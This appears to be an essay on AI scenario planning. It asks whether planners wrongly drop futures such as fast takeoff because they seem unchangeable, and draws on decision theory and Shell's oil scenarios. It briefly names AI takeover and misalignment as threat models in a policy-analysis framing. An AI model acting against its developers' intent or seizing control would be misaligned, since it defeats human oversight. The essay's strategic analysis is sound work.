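# Does filtering for actionable scenarios skew which AI futures strategists prepare for?

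## What does it mean to filter futures by whether anyone can act on them?

Scenario planning is a method for making decisions when nobody can forecast with much confidence. Planners write a small group of scenarios, called a scenario set, and test their plans against every one. Each scenario is a coherent account of one way the future could go, not a prediction. Oil companies and defence planners have used this method for decades, and governments and research groups now use it for artificial intelligence. A set has room for only a handful of futures, so planners discard most of the candidates. They usually drop a candidate because it is inconsistent or implausible, but sometimes they drop one because they can see nothing useful to do about it. Keeping or dropping a future for that last reason is called filtering for actionability.

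A strategy unit in a national technology ministry might have to advise on AI up to 2035. Its members list five futures. In the first, AI progress stalls. In the second, AI spreads slowly and most jobs change little. In the third, a few companies take most of the gains. In the fourth, two great powers race each other and cut corners on safety. In the fifth, AI systems take over AI research and within a few months outperform people at almost everything. Somebody says the fifth is "too fast for us to affect". Nobody disagrees, and the unit spends the afternoon on the other four, even though nobody has called the fifth unlikely.

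The ministry is invented, but a real team has documented a similar decision. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, built a set of AI scenarios from nine yes-or-no parameters, such as whether AI can at least triple the speed of AI research. These allow 512 combinations, and the team removed those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It excluded the combination of powerful open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) and no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers and the team wanted a manageable number of scenarios. Relevance to policy is a broader test than whether anyone can act on a scenario. The omission probably did little harm, since the excluded futures were fairly pleasant.

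### Likelihood and leverage

Likelihood is the probability that a future comes about, regardless of whether anyone can act on it. Leverage is how much good a given effort does if that future comes about. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note on when to spend resources on AI risk, estimates only leverage. A planner eventually needs both, and *Framing AI strategy* (Stein-Perlman, 2023) recommends prioritizing the futures where the product of the two is greatest. It also lists features that raise leverage: the planner has some control over the future, the planner can foresee it well enough to plan, and few others are working on it.

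Stein-Perlman also gives a rough formula for one source of low leverage. Let *p* be the chance that things turn out well in a given future. If each unit of effort adds the same amount to the logarithm of the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), then the gain in *p* from a little more effort is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is one half. Leverage as a fraction of that maximum is 4*p*(1 − *p*). A future with a 10 percent chance of turning out well scores 0.36, and one with a 1 percent chance scores about 0.04, so effort there achieves roughly a twenty-fifth of what it would at one half. Stein-Perlman treats the formula as tentative and admits to being confused about what *p* is in most futures. Since *p* is the chance of a good outcome once a future has arrived, not the chance that it arrives, a future could score 0.04 and still be the most likely one.

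Likelihood and leverage can therefore combine in four ways. The examples below take the point of view of the ministry in a mid-sized country. Their placement is illustrative, since people disagree about how likely several of them are.

| | High leverage | Low leverage |
|---|---|---|
| **Likely** | Criminals use AI to attack hospitals and power companies, which can patch their software and rehearse recovery beforehand | Two great powers race to build advanced AI and ignore what smaller countries ask of them |
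| **Unlikely** | The United States makes only good choices about AI for over a decade and wants detailed plans to follow | AI jumps in a single step from chatbots to a system that makes all human work obsolete |

The bottom-left example resembles a scenario in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, in which America makes only good choices through 2040. People can find that scenario useful without expecting it to happen, and one of its purposes is to give readers a standard for judging politicians' proposals. The bottom-right example comes from Google DeepMind, where Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) consider such a jump in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They expect that it would very likely bring a major problem they had not foreseen, but they judge that AI does not progress that way.

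Filtering for actionability removes the futures in the right-hand column, which nobody can act on. Little is lost by removing those in the bottom cell, but removing those in the top cell is debatable because they may well happen.

Leverage also depends on who is planning. Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of scope, meaning harms that arise between many people, organisations and AI systems with no single one at fault. They explain that such risks are much harder for an AI developer to address and often call for new norms or institutions. They also leave out races between developers, because restraint by some may accomplish little if one incautious developer presses ahead. Their argument concerns what one company can do, and they still call for broad agreement on safety standards. A legislature might be able to do a good deal more. But if companies leave races to governments, and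 small governments leave them to large ones, a future can be left out of every plan even though nobody has concluded that it is beyond everyone's control.

Even for a single planner, leverage depends on when the work is done. The official who said "too fast for us to affect" was picturing the months of the takeoff. The Center on Long-Term Risk's post *Strategic implications of AI scenarios* compares the first transition to advanced AI to an "event horizon", because what follows it is hard to predict and influence. That is a reason to work before the transition. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for the Global Priorities Project, go further and treat the speed that led the ministry to drop this future as a reason to work on it. They argue that technical safety research should generally focus on fast takeoffs, because so little other safety work would get done in them that each extra piece counts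 for more.

### Where a future drops out

Planners can fail to prepare for a future in three ways: they never write it down, they write it down but cut it from the scenario set, or they keep it in the set but make no plan for it.

Futures that nobody wrote down are the hardest loss to study because they leave no trace. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) describes a similar problem in current policy, which rests on a fairly small number of specific threat models and assumes that officials can identify and rank threats before they do harm. The choice of scenario parameters can have the same effect. CFG narrowed 25 candidate parameters to nine, and one it dropped was a "discontinuous take-off", in which a leading developer goes from half-automated AI research to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) in less than a month. The team classed this as an upstream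 cause that mostly raises the chance of misalignment, in which AI systems act against their developers' intent. The method therefore had no separate parameter for how abruptly AI takes off. However, the reason for dropping it had nothing to do with actionability, and automated AI research stayed among the nine. CFG's published set also includes a rapid takeoff driven by self-improving AI.

The ministry cut a future from the set. Outsiders can check such a cut only if the planners record it, as CFG did, and a remark made in a meeting rarely gets into the minutes.

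A future can also be included in a published set of scenarios without anyone preparing for it. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) includes a scenario called "Take-Off", but that doesn't oblige any British department to prepare for it. Shah and colleagues similarly name superintelligence, explain that it would have capabilities their approach does not address, and defer it until researchers know more about those capabilities. Anyone who reads the paper can see this gap, whereas the ministry's minister will not be able to see what was left out.

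The business scholars Michael Watkins and Max Bazerman described a similar sequence for corporate disasters. According to West's summary in *Best In Brief*, leaders have to recognise a threat, give it priority and mobilise against it. Failure at any of these steps leaves a company exposed, according to Istari's *Predictable surprises*, another summary of their article. The parallel is useful but loose, because Watkins and Bazerman had in mind events that leaders could have foreseen and prevented, whereas the ministry dropped its fifth future because it saw no way to prevent it.

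### Prevention and adaptation

"Can we affect it?" can refer to prevention, which changes whether a future comes about, or adaptation, which changes how well people fare if it does. A small country may have no influence over whether AI takes off in a few months but still have some influence over whether its hospitals keep running through those months.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from AI while holding fixed which capabilities developers create and how those capabilities spread. It describes harm as a chain in which someone develops a capability, others get access to it, someone uses it dangerously, the use does some initial harm, and wider damage follows. Adaptation works on the later links. In one of the paper's examples, a criminal uses a language model to write convincing emails to an arms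 manufacturer's staff, hoping to steal secrets and sell them to a foreign state. The company can respond without any change to the language model. It can make staff contact details harder to find, so that the attack is harder to mount. It can train employees to spot such emails and restrict who may open sensitive files, so that the attack fails. It can also keep false documents on its servers, so that a successful theft is worth less.

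The authors take the distinction from climate policy, which separates cutting emissions from adapting to a warmer world. They cite an OECD estimate that adaptation receives 27 percent of climate finance. They expect adaptation to AI to matter more as training gets cheaper, because more developers will be able to train AI and governments will find it harder to control what they all build. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise calls incident response and resilience necessary "particularly when prevention is difficult".

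A planner who counts only prevention will therefore underrate how much people can do about some futures. Focusing on prevention seems to be common. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) describes AI safety discussion as concentrated almost entirely on prevention and alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), and presents measures that help society withstand a loss of control as highly tractable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a reason to discount that optimism somewhat, rating current efforts to build resilience to AI as "uneven and largely untested". The limits of adaptation also depend on the future in question. If a fast takeoff ended in AI takeover, with AI systems gaining control of the future against human wishes, a well-drilled hospital might help very little.

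Whether an action counts as prevention or adaptation also depends on how the future is described. Patching a power company's software is prevention if the future is "hackers black out the country", and adaptation if it is "AI becomes very good at hacking". A team that describes its futures broadly enough can make nearly all of them look impossible to prevent.

### Fast takeoff, short timelines and locked-in races

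A fast takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level AI to far beyond it in months or less. Cotton-Barratt and Ord contrast it with a slow takeoff, which might last years or decades. Timelines are estimates of when AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that does most valuable cognitive work at least as well as people) or fully automated AI research will arrive. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30 percent, up from about 15 percent. That estimate doesn't cover what happens in 2029. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter, makes the same distinction. AGI could arrive in 2028 and take ten years to far surpass human ability, or arrive in 2050 and do it in three weeks.

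People confuse a fast takeoff with short timelines partly because "fast" sounds like "soon". They also define the milestones differently. Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* points out that people who expect AGI within a year or two tend to mean a milder kind of AGI, which makes the gap between AGI and superintelligence look longer. The post suggests that many people who worry little about AI now expect very short timelines and a very slow takeoff.

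Short timelines and fast takeoff may also go together in fact. Forethought expects slower takeoffs on longer timelines, because if each improvement in AI is difficult and expensive, AGI comes later and progress after it is slower too. The quickest feedback loop, in which AI improves its own software, is also likely to start before the slower ones that run through chip design and production. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues the opposite, that a slow takeoff is more likely if AGI comes soon, because the few leading developers today could still coordinate. Both are uncertain empirical claims. Evidence that AGI is close does not by itself show that takeoff will be fast, and a ministry that sets fast takeoff aside has no reason to set short timelines aside too.

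A race among AI developers or states is locked in if no participant can stop it alone and no reachable agreement would stop it. The second condition is much harder to establish, and Shah and colleagues' point about the incautious rival supports only the first.

### Choosing where to work and believing what is likely

The ministry's unit may have been right to set aside the fast-takeoff scenario. It has few staff, and they have little reason to spend time on a future in which they can achieve nothing. The unit could make that choice whether it thought a fast takeoff 5 percent or 50 percent likely. The problem would arise six months later, when the minister asks what AI might do by 2035 and an official who was not at the meeting describes only the four scenarios in the file. The minister would then plan as if a fast takeoff had zero probability, even though nobody had argued that it was improbable.

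Cotton-Barratt and Ord describe a related error. They think researchers doing technical safety work may reasonably assume a fast takeoff, because early work matters most in that scenario. But they call it a mistake to assume the same when choosing an overall strategy, since that choice may change how likely a fast takeoff is. An assumption that suits one task can mislead people doing another, who may not know why it was made.

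Shah and colleagues handle this temptation carefully. They concede that a single-step jump to an all-powerful system would probably defeat their approach, then write, "Luckily, AI progress does not appear to be this discontinuous." So convenient a belief deserves scrutiny, but they offer separate grounds for it, from historical base rates and the record of AI progress so far. Their assumption is also narrow. It rules out large jumps in capability when computing power and research effort grow gradually, but it doesn't limit speed in calendar time, so a takeoff lasting a few months remains possible on their view.

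A less careful planner might set a future aside because nobody can change it and, in time, come to assume it will not happen, which is the possibility that matters for the minister. strategy+business' *To see the future more clearly find your blind spots* lists "there's nothing I can do to stop it anyway" among the rationalisations behind denial, directly after the thought that the event will not be so bad. This is a business magazine's observation with no experiment behind it, but it does associate powerlessness with disbelief. Disbelief could also lead planners to claim they are powerless. The official at the whiteboard may have privately thought a fast takeoff was far-fetched and said "too fast for us to affect" because it was more polite. Nobody could tell from the finished scenario set whether that was the reason.

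## When is it rational to ignore a future you cannot change?

The official who called a fast takeoff "too fast for us to affect" had a respectable argument. If every available plan turns out equally well or badly in some future, that future gives nobody a reason to prefer one plan to another. A planner can leave that future out of the comparison, however likely it is, and still choose the right plan.

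### Why equal payoffs cancel

Orthodox decision theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* explains, advises people who face uncertainty to maximise expected utility. To find a plan's expected value, a planner multiplies its payoff in each future by the probability of that future and adds up the results. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability of future *i*, and let *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ be the payoffs of plans A and B in it. If neither plan changes the probabilities, the difference between them is

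EV(A) − EV(B) = Σ *p*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ)

If two plans have equal payoffs in a future, that future adds nothing to the difference between their expected payoffs, whether its probability is 1 percent or 90 percent. Planners who drop such a future may rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 100 percent. If the dropped future had probability *q*, rescaling divides every difference between plans by 1 − *q*, which widens the gaps between the plans but keeps their order the same.

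The statistician Leonard Savage reached a similar result without taking probabilities for granted in *Foundations of Statistics* (1972). He describes a businessman considering buying a property just before a presidential election. The businessman would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he should buy without waiting to find out. Savage called this the sure-thing principle and based one of his formal postulates on it. Under this postulate, if two acts have the same consequences outside some event, a person's preference between them should not change when those consequences change, as long as the two acts still share them. So if all the ministry's plans fare the same in a fast takeoff, the unit doesn't need to know whether it would bring mild disruption or catastrophe to choose among them.

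The philosopher Jacob Ross (2006) uses similar reasoning about moral theories in *Rejecting ethical deflationism*. He argues that people deciding how to act should set aside any theory on which no action is better than any other, however probable it is. In his example, quoted in *Rejecting Supererogationism* (Tarsney 2018), he must send a runaway trolley left or right. He is 99 percent confident that nothing matters morally and 1 percent confident in a theory on which he should send it left. He should send it left, because that theory gives him a reason to and he has no reason to send it right. A planner who is 99 percent sure that nothing can be done could likewise plan for the other 1 percent.

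Tarsney discusses two objections to Ross. The first, from the philosopher William MacAskill, is that a nihilist denies that anyone can compare options, rather than rating them all as equal. Following whichever theories rank the options can then produce a circular ranking, if one theory ranks only O above P, another only P above Q, and a third only Q above O. Tarsney answers with a looser definition of equality, under which nihilism trivially makes all options equal because it implies that nothing is better than anything else. He is more worried by the second objection, that someone nearly sure that no "should" claim is true ought also to doubt Ross's rule, which is itself a "should" claim. Neither objection weakens the argument about futures much, because anyone can compare two plans that both fail in a fast takeoff, and expecting to be powerless in one future is no reason to doubt decision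 theory.

Experimental evidence also suggests that this kind of filtering helps people choose well. In *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle*, Esponda and Vespa (2023) gave 1,164 participants classic problems in which a choice affects the payoff only in some states of the world. In one, a computer draws a ball from an urn with seven white balls and three black ones. The participant and two computers then vote on its colour, and the participant wins $5 if the majority is right. If the ball is white, both computers vote white, so the participant's vote makes no difference. If it is black, the computers split and the participant decides the result. The participant should therefore vote black even though the ball is probably white, but many people vote white.

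Esponda and Vespa asked some participants to choose specifically for the case in which their choice mattered. In four of the five problems, this cut the rate of choices that broke the standard rules by about half. In two problems, the researchers also tried just telling participants that their choice mattered only in that case, which produced no statistically significant improvement. However, the experimenters had already worked out which states were irrelevant and told participants exactly what they would receive in them, whereas the ministry has to work that out for itself.

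### A worked example with three plans

Suppose the ministry has narrowed its list to three futures: gradual AI progress, a managed race in which countries compete within agreed limits, and a fast takeoff. Plan A trains inspectors and writes safety standards. Plan B does some of that and makes a few emergency preparations. Plan C spends nearly everything on keeping essential services running through a sudden shock. The payoffs below are invented and measure each plan's gain over doing nothing.

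| | Gradual (30%) | Managed race (20%) | Fast takeoff (50%) | Expected value | Expected value without fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plan A** | 10 | 6 | 0 | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| **Plan B** | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| **Plan C** | 0 | 2 | 9 | 4.9 | 0.8 |

If A and B are the only options, A is the sound choice because its expected value is 4.2 and B's is 2.9. A achieves nothing in the most likely future, but that is not a good reason to reject it. Leaving fast takeoff out of the comparison doesn't change the choice either, even though the payoffs there are unequal. A's advantage in the other two futures is worth 2.8 in expected value, while B's advantage in a fast takeoff is worth only 1.5.

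Plan C changes the answer. It scores 4.9 and beats A, because its 4.5-point advantage in a fast takeoff outweighs its 3.8-point deficit in the other futures. But suppose the unit had deleted fast takeoff before anyone thought of C, and rescaled the other probabilities to 60 and 40 percent. A would then score 8.4 and C would score 0.8. An official who proposed C would seem to be wasting everyone's time. More probably, nobody would propose it, since nearly all its benefits come in a future the unit no longer discusses.

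The deletion also makes A look twice as valuable as it is, which matters when the finance ministry asks whether to fund it. If A costs 6 points, the unit will report a net gain of 2.4, when the true figure is a loss of 1.8. The equal-payoff argument doesn't apply here, because the ministry pays for A in every future, and in a fast takeoff A leaves it 6 points worse off than doing nothing. Once planners count costs, the chance of a future in which nothing works is a reason to spend less.

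### When dropping a future changes the choice

Dropping a future is harmless under the following conditions:

- No plan changes how likely the future is.
- The plans, with their costs included, do equally well in it, or differ by too little to outweigh their differences elsewhere.
- Somebody has looked for plans that would help in it.
- Nothing that people could learn in time, at a reasonable cost, would change the choice.
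- People use the remaining probabilities only to compare the plans on the list.

"Too fast for us to affect" usually means that our influence is small, and a small influence on a likely future can matter. Ross treats this case separately. When a theory leaves only a little at stake, he weighs its probability against its disparity, which is the gap between the value of the best option and the average value of the others. With all three plans available, fast takeoff has a disparity of 7.5 and a probability of 50 percent, which multiply to 3.75. Gradual progress gives only 2.7, so by that measure the ministry should drop fast takeoff last.

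A small influence on an unlikely future is much safer to ignore. If the chance of a fast takeoff were 5 percent, with the other two futures in the same proportion as before, C would have to gain more than 144 points there to beat A. At 50 percent, it would need more than 7.6. The two plans score the same when the chance of a fast takeoff is about 46 percent, so the unit can't choose between them without estimating the probability of the future it wanted to skip.

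High stakes can also make a small influence valuable. If a catastrophe would lose 1,000 points, a plan that cuts its chance in a fast takeoff by one percentage point gains 10 points in that scenario, more than C does. Arguments about which AI timelines to work on depend on the same product of likelihood and leverage. Planning only for worlds where success is possible can go wrong if planners round a small chance of success down to zero.

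A plan can also change how likely a future is. Pearl (2016), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, retells the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's counterexample to Savage. This time the election is for mayor, and the businessman believes that buying the property would help the Democrat win and that the Democrat would be a disaster for the city whether or not he buys. Buying would be a good deal after the election, whoever had won, but a terrible one before it, because it makes the disaster more likely. Pearl therefore limits the sure-thing principle to cases where the person's choice doesn't change the probability of the event.

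This problem isn't visible in the ministry's table, which lists gains over doing nothing and leaves out how bad each future is. Suppose the country scores −30 in a fast takeoff under every plan, and a plan D gains 2 under gradual progress, 4 in a managed race and nothing in a fast takeoff. A does better than D in two futures and equally badly in the third. But if A includes research subsidies that raise the chance of a fast takeoff from 50 to 60 percent, and the other two futures become proportionally less likely, A's expected score is −14.64 and D's is −13.6. D is the better choice because A makes a fast takeoff more likely, even though nobody can improve that future once it has begun. A unit that asked only what it could do in that future would have missed this.

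Sometimes all the plans on a list do equally well only because the list is too short. Savage illustrates his theory with a man making an omelet, who has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. He can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Savage adds that this list is inadequate if one also wants to consider what happens after a bad egg goes into the bowl. "Break into bowl" should then be split into several acts, such as breaking the egg into the bowl and having toast if the omelet is ruined. Having toast is a form of adaptation. A team that lists only ways to stop a fast takeoff may find that they all score zero without having considered adaptations such as backup systems for hospitals.

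*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives a similar formal result for reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards. It examines when an agent can plan with a simplified model of its environment. Two models are equivalent if they lead to the same updates in the agent's value estimates, for given sets of policies (rules for choosing actions) and value functions. As these sets grow, fewer models remain equivalent, until only a perfect description of the environment is left. The result concerns algorithms, but it closely parallels the ministry's case. The ministry could safely leave out fast takeoff when choosing between A and B, but not once C became an option.

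### Influence that planners could discover

In the omelet example, the man can also break the egg into a saucer, which means an extra dish to wash but lets him see the egg before he decides. Planners don't know how much influence they have, but they can often similarly try to find out before deciding.

Suppose C is equally likely to gain 18 points or lose 18 in a fast takeoff, and nobody knows which. On average neither C nor A gains anything there, so without further information a fast takeoff doesn't affect the choice between them, and A wins by 4.2 expected points to 0.4. If a study could establish beforehand whether C would help or backfire, the ministry could choose accordingly. It would switch to C if C would help, expecting 9.4 points, and stay with A if C would backfire, expecting 4.2. The average is 6.8, so the study is worth up to 2.6 points. A unit that had deleted the fast takeoff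 scenario would see no value in the study, because no result could make C look better than A.

It may not always be better to know. In *Don't Stop Believing (Hold onto That Warm Fuzzy Feeling)*, Elliott and Isserow agree that people should want accurate beliefs if all else is equal. But they argue that, given what people tend to care about, an ordinary person probably should not accept an offer to learn the truth about moral nihilism. A ministry might likewise worry that proof of its powerlessness would demoralise its staff. That harm would count against the 2.6 points, but it seems unlikely to be large for a study of emergency planning.

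### When other people use the numbers

The unit's 60 percent for gradual progress is correct only if we assume there is no fast takeoff. Without that assumption, the unit's own figure was 30 percent. Once the 60 percent is in a spreadsheet, it is easy to mistake it for the overall probability.

Suppose the health ministry borrows the figures to decide whether to buy backup systems, which cost 1 point in every future and save 5 points in a fast takeoff. With the original probabilities, the systems have an expected net gain of 1.5 points. With the borrowed ones, they have an expected loss of 1 point, so the ministry turns them down. Nobody made an arithmetic mistake, and the first unit may have chosen the right plan for its own purposes.

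Kim (2012), in *The Context-Sensitivity of Rationality and Knowledge*, argues that which beliefs are rational can change from one decision to another, because each decision requires people to identify which possibilities are relevant. If that is right, the unit could reasonably use 60 and 40 percent in its own meeting, but that would not entitle the health ministry to copy those figures. *General agents contain world models* (2025) offers a mathematical counterpart, proving that any agent that performs well enough on a sufficiently diverse set of goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment, and that more complex goals require a more accurate model. A rough picture of the future may be enough for one decision, but a government bases hundreds of decisions on its picture.

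Savage calls an event null, or virtually impossible, if a person is indifferent between all acts given that event, including acts that nobody has offered. The payoffs in a null event are therefore irrelevant to every decision. When the ministry's plans happen to do equally well in a fast takeoff, the payoffs there are irrelevant only to the choice among those plans. A unit that then removes the fast takeoff from its files is wrongly treating it as irrelevant to every decision.

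Distinguishing acceptance from belief allows a more careful approach. *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief* argues that people can accept a proposition they don't believe when they want to reason and act as if it were true. Officials can accept "there will be no fast takeoff" for an afternoon while still believing that there is a 50 percent chance of one. But their readers see only the premise and may mistake it for a forecast. In Esponda and Vespa's experiment, someone who took a sensible participant's vote for black as a prediction would be wrong 70 percent of the time.

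### Limited time and attention

A defender of filtering can reply that meeting all these conditions would take too much work. With five futures and ten plans, the unit must estimate fifty payoffs, and each new future adds ten more. Savage makes the same point about his own theory. Taken to its extreme, "look before you leap" would require a person to choose a policy for their whole life by considering every possible state of the world, and he thinks people couldn't plan even a picnic that way. They have to consider only what he calls small worlds, since "there are innumerable bridges one cannot afford to cross" in advance. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) similarly says that the models AI agents use need to capture only the properties of the world that matter for their purpose.

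Considering more futures can also lead people to make worse choices. In *Failures in Contingent Reasoning*, Martínez-Marquina, Niederle and Vespa (2019) point out that a person who moves from one known state to several possible ones has more values to consider and no longer knows which state is the true one. In their experiment, this uncertainty itself led to worse choices and accounted for a substantial part of people's difficulty. A team might therefore do better by thinking carefully about two futures than by thinking hazily about six.

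The example also partly supports the defender. Finding C raises the ministry's expected score from 4.2 to 4.9, a gain of 0.7. If a search had only a one in ten chance of finding a plan as good as C, its expected gain would be 0.07 points, less than 2 percent of A's value. A busy unit could reasonably decline to spend a month on it. The answer would be different if the stakes in a fast takeoff were hundreds of points, or if nobody had yet spent even an hour looking.

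This reply is a good reason to spend little time on a future, but a much weaker reason to delete it. The unit could keep one line in its file: "fast takeoff, 50 percent, no useful plan found after a short search". That line takes a minute to write, keeps A's score at 4.2, and gives the health ministry the probability it needs. It is harder to decide how long to search before writing it. Savage could not formulate criteria for choosing a small world and suspected that the choice depends on judgement and experience.

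## How do scenario planners choose which futures to keep?

Savage left the choice of a small world to judgement and experience. Scenario planners make such choices professionally, and several have described how they do it. *The current state of scenario development* (Bishop, Hines and Collins, 2007) counts eight categories of technique with 23 variations. According to *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), the standard technique is "intuitive logics", in which a team works out a few plausible stories by reasoning, without attaching probabilities to them.

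### From driving forces to four stories

Wright and Goodwin set out the steps of scenario planning in *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability*. A team lists the forces that could shape the future and separates the uncertain ones from those it considers settled. It sorts them as social, technological, economic, ecological or political, then draws arrows from each force to the ones it influences. Forces linked by arrows form clusters. The team picks the two clusters that combine the greatest impact on the organisation with the greatest uncertainty. It chooses two possible outcomes for each cluster, which gives four combinations, and writes a story that leads from the present to each combination. Members may also ask what competitors, regulators and customers would do as a story unfolds. Finally, the team tests the organisation's strategies against all four stories.

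On paper, the standard method doesn't filter for actionability. Impact and uncertainty concern what might happen to an organisation, so a force entirely beyond its control can score highest on both. If the ministry's unit had followed these steps and picked the speed of AI takeoff and cooperation between the great powers as its two clusters, two of its four stories would have contained a fast takeoff, and nobody would have asked whether the ministry could influence it.

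The method can still lose futures for other reasons. Every scenario needs a chain of causes that starts in the present. One of the two authors has run regular exercises for a large British defence company, where participants sometimes propose meteor collisions or alien invasions. These don't qualify, because nothing happening now leads to them. A fast takeoff has a possible chain of causes, through automated AI research, but a team with no AI specialists might not be able to trace it. Since two clusters of uncertainties shape all four scenarios, a future that depends on a third uncertainty may be left out.

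If a scenario set has no probabilities, the health ministry can't borrow a misleading "60 percent" from it, but readers can still make a looser version of the same mistake. McKinsey's *The use and abuse of scenarios*, which draws on a consultant's 25 years of building scenarios, warns that organisations that sort the world into four boxes may come to believe only four kinds of outcome are possible.

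### Why Shell's first scenarios changed no decisions

The best-known scenarios in business come from the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, where the economist Pierre Wack directed the work from 1971 to 1981. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) describes several failures that came before this success. His first attempt, at Shell's French subsidiary, combined two uncertainties: how much natural gas would be available and whether France would liberalise its oil market. The four scenarios this produced suggested only obvious strategies that conflicted with one another.

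In 1971 Shell's planners wrote four scenarios for the whole company: existing trends continued, oil-producing governments tripled their tax take, economic growth was low, or coal and nuclear power displaced oil. The set was internally consistent and covered a wide range, but Shell's top managers found nothing in it to act on.

Wack argues that these managers could cope with uncertainty, though planners in this position often conclude that managers can't. The managers regularly decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on wells that might turn out dry, but for those decisions they had geological theory, comparisons with similar rock formations, and familiar ways to spread the risk. The scenarios gave them raw uncertainties and no basis for judging them. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2025), in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, instead attribute the problem to a small group of planners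 in London who wrote the early scenarios without involving enough senior leaders. The two explanations are compatible, but Wack's implies that the ministry's unit needs better analysis, while the other implies that it needs to involve the minister in writing the scenarios.

Wack's remedy was to look for what he called predetermined elements, which are events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have not yet unfolded. For example, once heavy monsoon rain has fallen on the upper Ganges, people downstream can expect major effects at Rishikesh within two days and at Allahabad three or four days later.

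Shell's planners worked out what each oil-producing country stood to gain and concluded that a disruption was coming, though they could not say when. Under all four of the 1971 scenarios, Iran's reserves would shrink quickly relative to its production, so Iran would do better to raise prices than to keep pumping more. Saudi Arabia had ample oil, but in most scenarios it would earn more from it than its government could usefully spend. No country had both large reserves and a large capacity to use the revenue, so none had a reason to produce as much as the importing countries expected to buy.

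Looking for predetermined elements works against filtering for actionability, because planners must build developments that are close to certain into every story, including those that nobody in the organisation can stop. They also need strong evidence that a development is predetermined. Wack thought that most errors in studies of the future came from poor observation rather than poor reasoning. The ministry could not call a fast takeoff predetermined without evidence comparable to rain that has already fallen, so it would have to treat the speed of takeoff as an uncertainty.

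### Planning for an oil shock that Shell could not stop

In September 1972 the planners showed top management six new scenarios in two families. In the A family, which the planners considered more likely, oil supplies were disrupted around 1975, and the scenarios differed in whether private enterprise, government intervention or nothing solved the problem. In the B family, the world somehow found enough energy. The planners included it largely to show managers how much they would have to believe to expect business as usual.

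One B scenario, for example, required three very unlikely conditions. Every oil region would have to yield very large discoveries at the same time, although Shell's exploration staff gave each region only a 30 percent chance. The producing countries would have to be willing to deplete their one valuable resource. And because no spare capacity would be left anywhere, there could be no wars, accidents or unexpected peaks in demand. Another B scenario required ten years of low growth just as a boom was beginning.

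By 1973 Shell's planners had discarded the whole B family of comfortable futures as implausible and made their baseline a disruption that Shell could not prevent. This was nearly the opposite of what the ministry did.

Shell's planners also worked out what the disruption would mean for each part of the company. They told the managers responsible for exploration and production that Shell was about to lose most of its drilling concessions. They told refiners and marketers to prepare for slow growth, which meant that a few normal years would no longer make up for building too much. They urged Shell to decentralise because the shock would affect each country differently. Because they didn't know when it would come, they simulated it before, during and after an ordinary economic downturn. They also wrote two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption arrived five or fifteen years late, to measure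 how much Shell would regret having prepared too soon. Nearly all of this work was about adapting to the disruption. Shell (2013) likewise writes in its anniversary history that the early scenarios included choices that would reduce the impact.

The embargo came in October 1973. According to the management writer Art Kleiner in strategy+business' *The man who saw the future*, Shell's planners had warned that oil might rise from $2 a barrel to as much as $10, and by 1975 it had reached $13. Kleiner credits the scenarios with helping Shell move from a weak financial position to joint leadership of the industry. He also reports that everybody in the industry knew change in the Arab world was about to upset the oil market, but nobody was prepared to do anything about it. If so, the other companies expected the disruption and still didn't plan for it.

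*Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history based on Shell's scenario archives, calls some later accounts of the company's scenario work mythologisation. Even Wack himself reported less success than his account's reputation suggests. He found that no more than a third of Shell's main decision centres acted on the 1972 scenarios, and he admits that the events of October 1973 convinced the managers who still had doubts. Shell also treated the future as partly within its influence. Its planners briefed the governments of the main oil-importing countries, and gave up on them only after concluding that they would not react until the crisis had begun. *Ghost in a Shell* adds that the company later used scenarios to look for exploitable divisions within OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries.

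Still, the case is good evidence against the claim that scenario planners drop futures they can't prevent. It is weaker evidence about futures in which nothing helps, because Shell had high leverage in the oil shock. The shock was likely and Shell couldn't prevent it, but the company could respond by building fewer refineries, ordering fewer tankers and spending less.

Hughes (2011), in *The methodological basis for low carbon scenarios*, describes how Herman Kahn, an analyst at the American defence research organisation RAND, wrote scenarios of nuclear war that many people found unthinkable. Kahn argued that studying such a war could show which civil preparations might help more people survive it, and which diplomatic moves would make it more or less likely. Even when he kept a future that looked hopeless, he defended the work on the grounds that people could do something about it.

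*Ghost in a Shell* finds almost no mention in Shell's scenario archives of the environmental effects of burning fossil fuels, and concludes that the scenarios did not address carbon dioxide in the atmosphere until the late 1980s. A confidential planning report from 1988 accepted that the industry had a part to play, but described the issues as "ones that only governments can tackle". An AI company uses the same reasoning when it leaves races between developers to governments. But this reasoning can't explain why the earlier scenarios left the subject out, and Shell had an obvious commercial reason not to dwell on it.

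### Criteria for and against actionable futures

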